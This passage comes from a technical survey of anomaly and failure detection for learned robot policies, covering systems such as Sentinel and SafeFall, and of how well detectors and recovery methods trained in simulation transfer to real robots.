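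Most of the benefit came from restarting. In the door task, the pause solved the problem in 3 of 48 attempts, the small movement in 3 of 45 and the restart in 9 of 42. The pause may often have been too short. In the bowl task, for example, the experimenters removed each anomaly after five to eight seconds. A robot that simply restarted every so often might also have done well, but Santhanam and colleagues did not test one.

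The detector's errors explain why there were so many attempts. In a separate test on 467 door-handle images, it caught 82% of the anomalous ones, and 74% of its alarms were correct. This works out to false alarms on about 7.5% of normal images, or roughly one a second at the detector's speed of 15 images a second. Some false alarms occurred because the robot's motion blurred the images. The detector also missed some collisions with the handle, which caused most of the remaining failures.

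This many false alarms are acceptable for a fixed robot arm because a needless pause delays it by only a few seconds. The arm can also return to its starting position and restart, which a car can't do after it has met an obstacle.

### Failures that look normal in every image

A detector that compares single images would also miss a robot that has stopped making progress in an ordinary-looking scene. Wagh and colleagues found that prediction error did worse than chance when an arm stalled, with an AUROC below 0.5, because the next image was almost the same as the last and so easy to predict.

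Sentinel, which Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes, looks for two kinds of failure that develop over time. The first is erratic behaviour. The policies it monitors learned by imitation, and they plan several actions at once, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel samples many plans at each point and adds up how much they disagree about the overlapping steps:

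inconsistency = Σ D(old plans for the shared steps, new plans for the same steps)

D measures the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose a robot can pass a chair on either side. If half of its plans go left and half go right, and its next set of plans is split the same way, D is close to zero. If nearly all of its plans go left at one moment and right at the next, D is large, even though every camera image shows an ordinary chair.

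In the second kind of failure, the robot consistently pursues the wrong action, such as putting an object in the wrong place. Its plans still agree with each other, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge whether a video of the run shows progress on the task. In a simulated box-closing task, the model reported a failure in every run, including the successful ones, when it received only one image. With video, it passed 91% of the successful runs and caught 77% of the failures.

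The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, but detectors that compared image features with those from normal runs raised an alarm in every one of those successful runs.

On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised a false alarm in one of 10 successes. The consistency check alone caught 8 failures, and the video check caught 9. The video check did better on the real robot than in simulation, perhaps because vision-language models are trained largely on real images. However, its vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be fast enough to detect a stalled robot but is too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

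Sentinel's test supports the method on real hardware, but it doesn't show that an alarm tuned in simulation would have worked there, because the threshold for the consistency check came from 10 successful runs of the real robot. Even a threshold set at the highest score from those 10 runs would be expected to cause a false alarm in one of every 11 new normal runs, by the ranking formula for false alarms.

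### Learning to fall

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most complete transfer of both an alarm and an emergency response to a real robot. It trained both parts in simulation for the Unitree G1, again using body sensors and no images. A small network predicts when a fall has become unavoidable. An RL policy then takes over and turns the body so that sturdy parts hit the ground before the head and hands.

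In simulation, the alarm came 0.41 seconds before impact on average, and the network misclassified 0.06% of stable moments as falls. Training it to react earlier gave 0.70 seconds of warning but raised the error rate to 0.16%.

Meng and colleagues tested their method on a real G1 robot by pushing it as it walked, making it step off a 30-centimetre platform and tripping it as it ran. The peak impulse, which measures how hard the robot hit the ground, was 22% lower than when the motors simply went soft. In simulation the reduction was 18%, but it was measured over a much shorter time window, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Gentle pushes caused no false alarms. The paper doesn't say how many real falls or pushes there were, and the method works only on nearly flat ground. Training also included pushes and trips, so the real tests mostly measured transfer from simulation to the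 robot, and only partly the response to something new.

Other humanoid studies test less of the sequence. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers switched on the falling policy as they pushed the robot, so the trial tested the response without an alarm. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), Feng, Singh and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether a balancing controller could still prevent a fall. The monitor treats uncertain states as unrecoverable and switches to the balancing controller early. They measured its accuracy in simulation and only demonstrated the monitor on a real robot.

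### What moved from simulation to the real machine

| Test | Learned in simulation | Learned or set with real data | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT | Policy and detector | Alarm thresholds | 56 of 63 anomalies caught, 1 false alarm in 15 normal runs |
| Wagh and colleagues | Detector, at least in part | Policy and recovery | Half of failures caught, 3 of 21 rescued |
| Santhanam and colleagues, door handle | Policy | Detector | Success with anomalies rose from 0% to 75% |
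| Santhanam and colleagues, bowl | Nothing | Policy and detector | Success with anomalies rose from 48% to 60% |
| Sentinel | Nothing | Policy and alarm threshold | 10 of 10 failures caught, 1 false alarm in 10 successes |
| SafeFall | Detector and response | Nothing reported | Impact 22% lower than with soft motors |

The two detectors that transferred successfully from simulation, in RAPT and SafeFall, both use body sensors. This may be because simulators reproduce joint angles more accurately than the appearance of a room, although the tasks and faults also differed. The camera-based alarms that worked on real robots used real data. In another example, *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a camera monitor caught 15 of 18 failures on a real packing task, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. In a simulated sorting task, the robot recovered from 11 of 12. But the monitor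 was trained on labelled runs of both tasks, so the similar results don't measure transfer.

There is little evidence on whether the best recovery method in simulation is also the best on a real robot. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) compared three methods, which succeeded in 15, 12 and 11 of 30 real trials. The differences were smaller than in simulation, partly because errors in vision and grasping built up until no method could recover. With one trained policy per method and so few trials, the ranking on the real robot could easily be due to chance.

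None of these studies staged the same emergencies in simulation and on a real machine and compared the outcomes case by case. Nor did any of them test the full sequence a car would need, in which an RL agent trained in simulation is driving, a camera alarm detects an obstacle nobody had foreseen, and a response begins early enough to avoid it.
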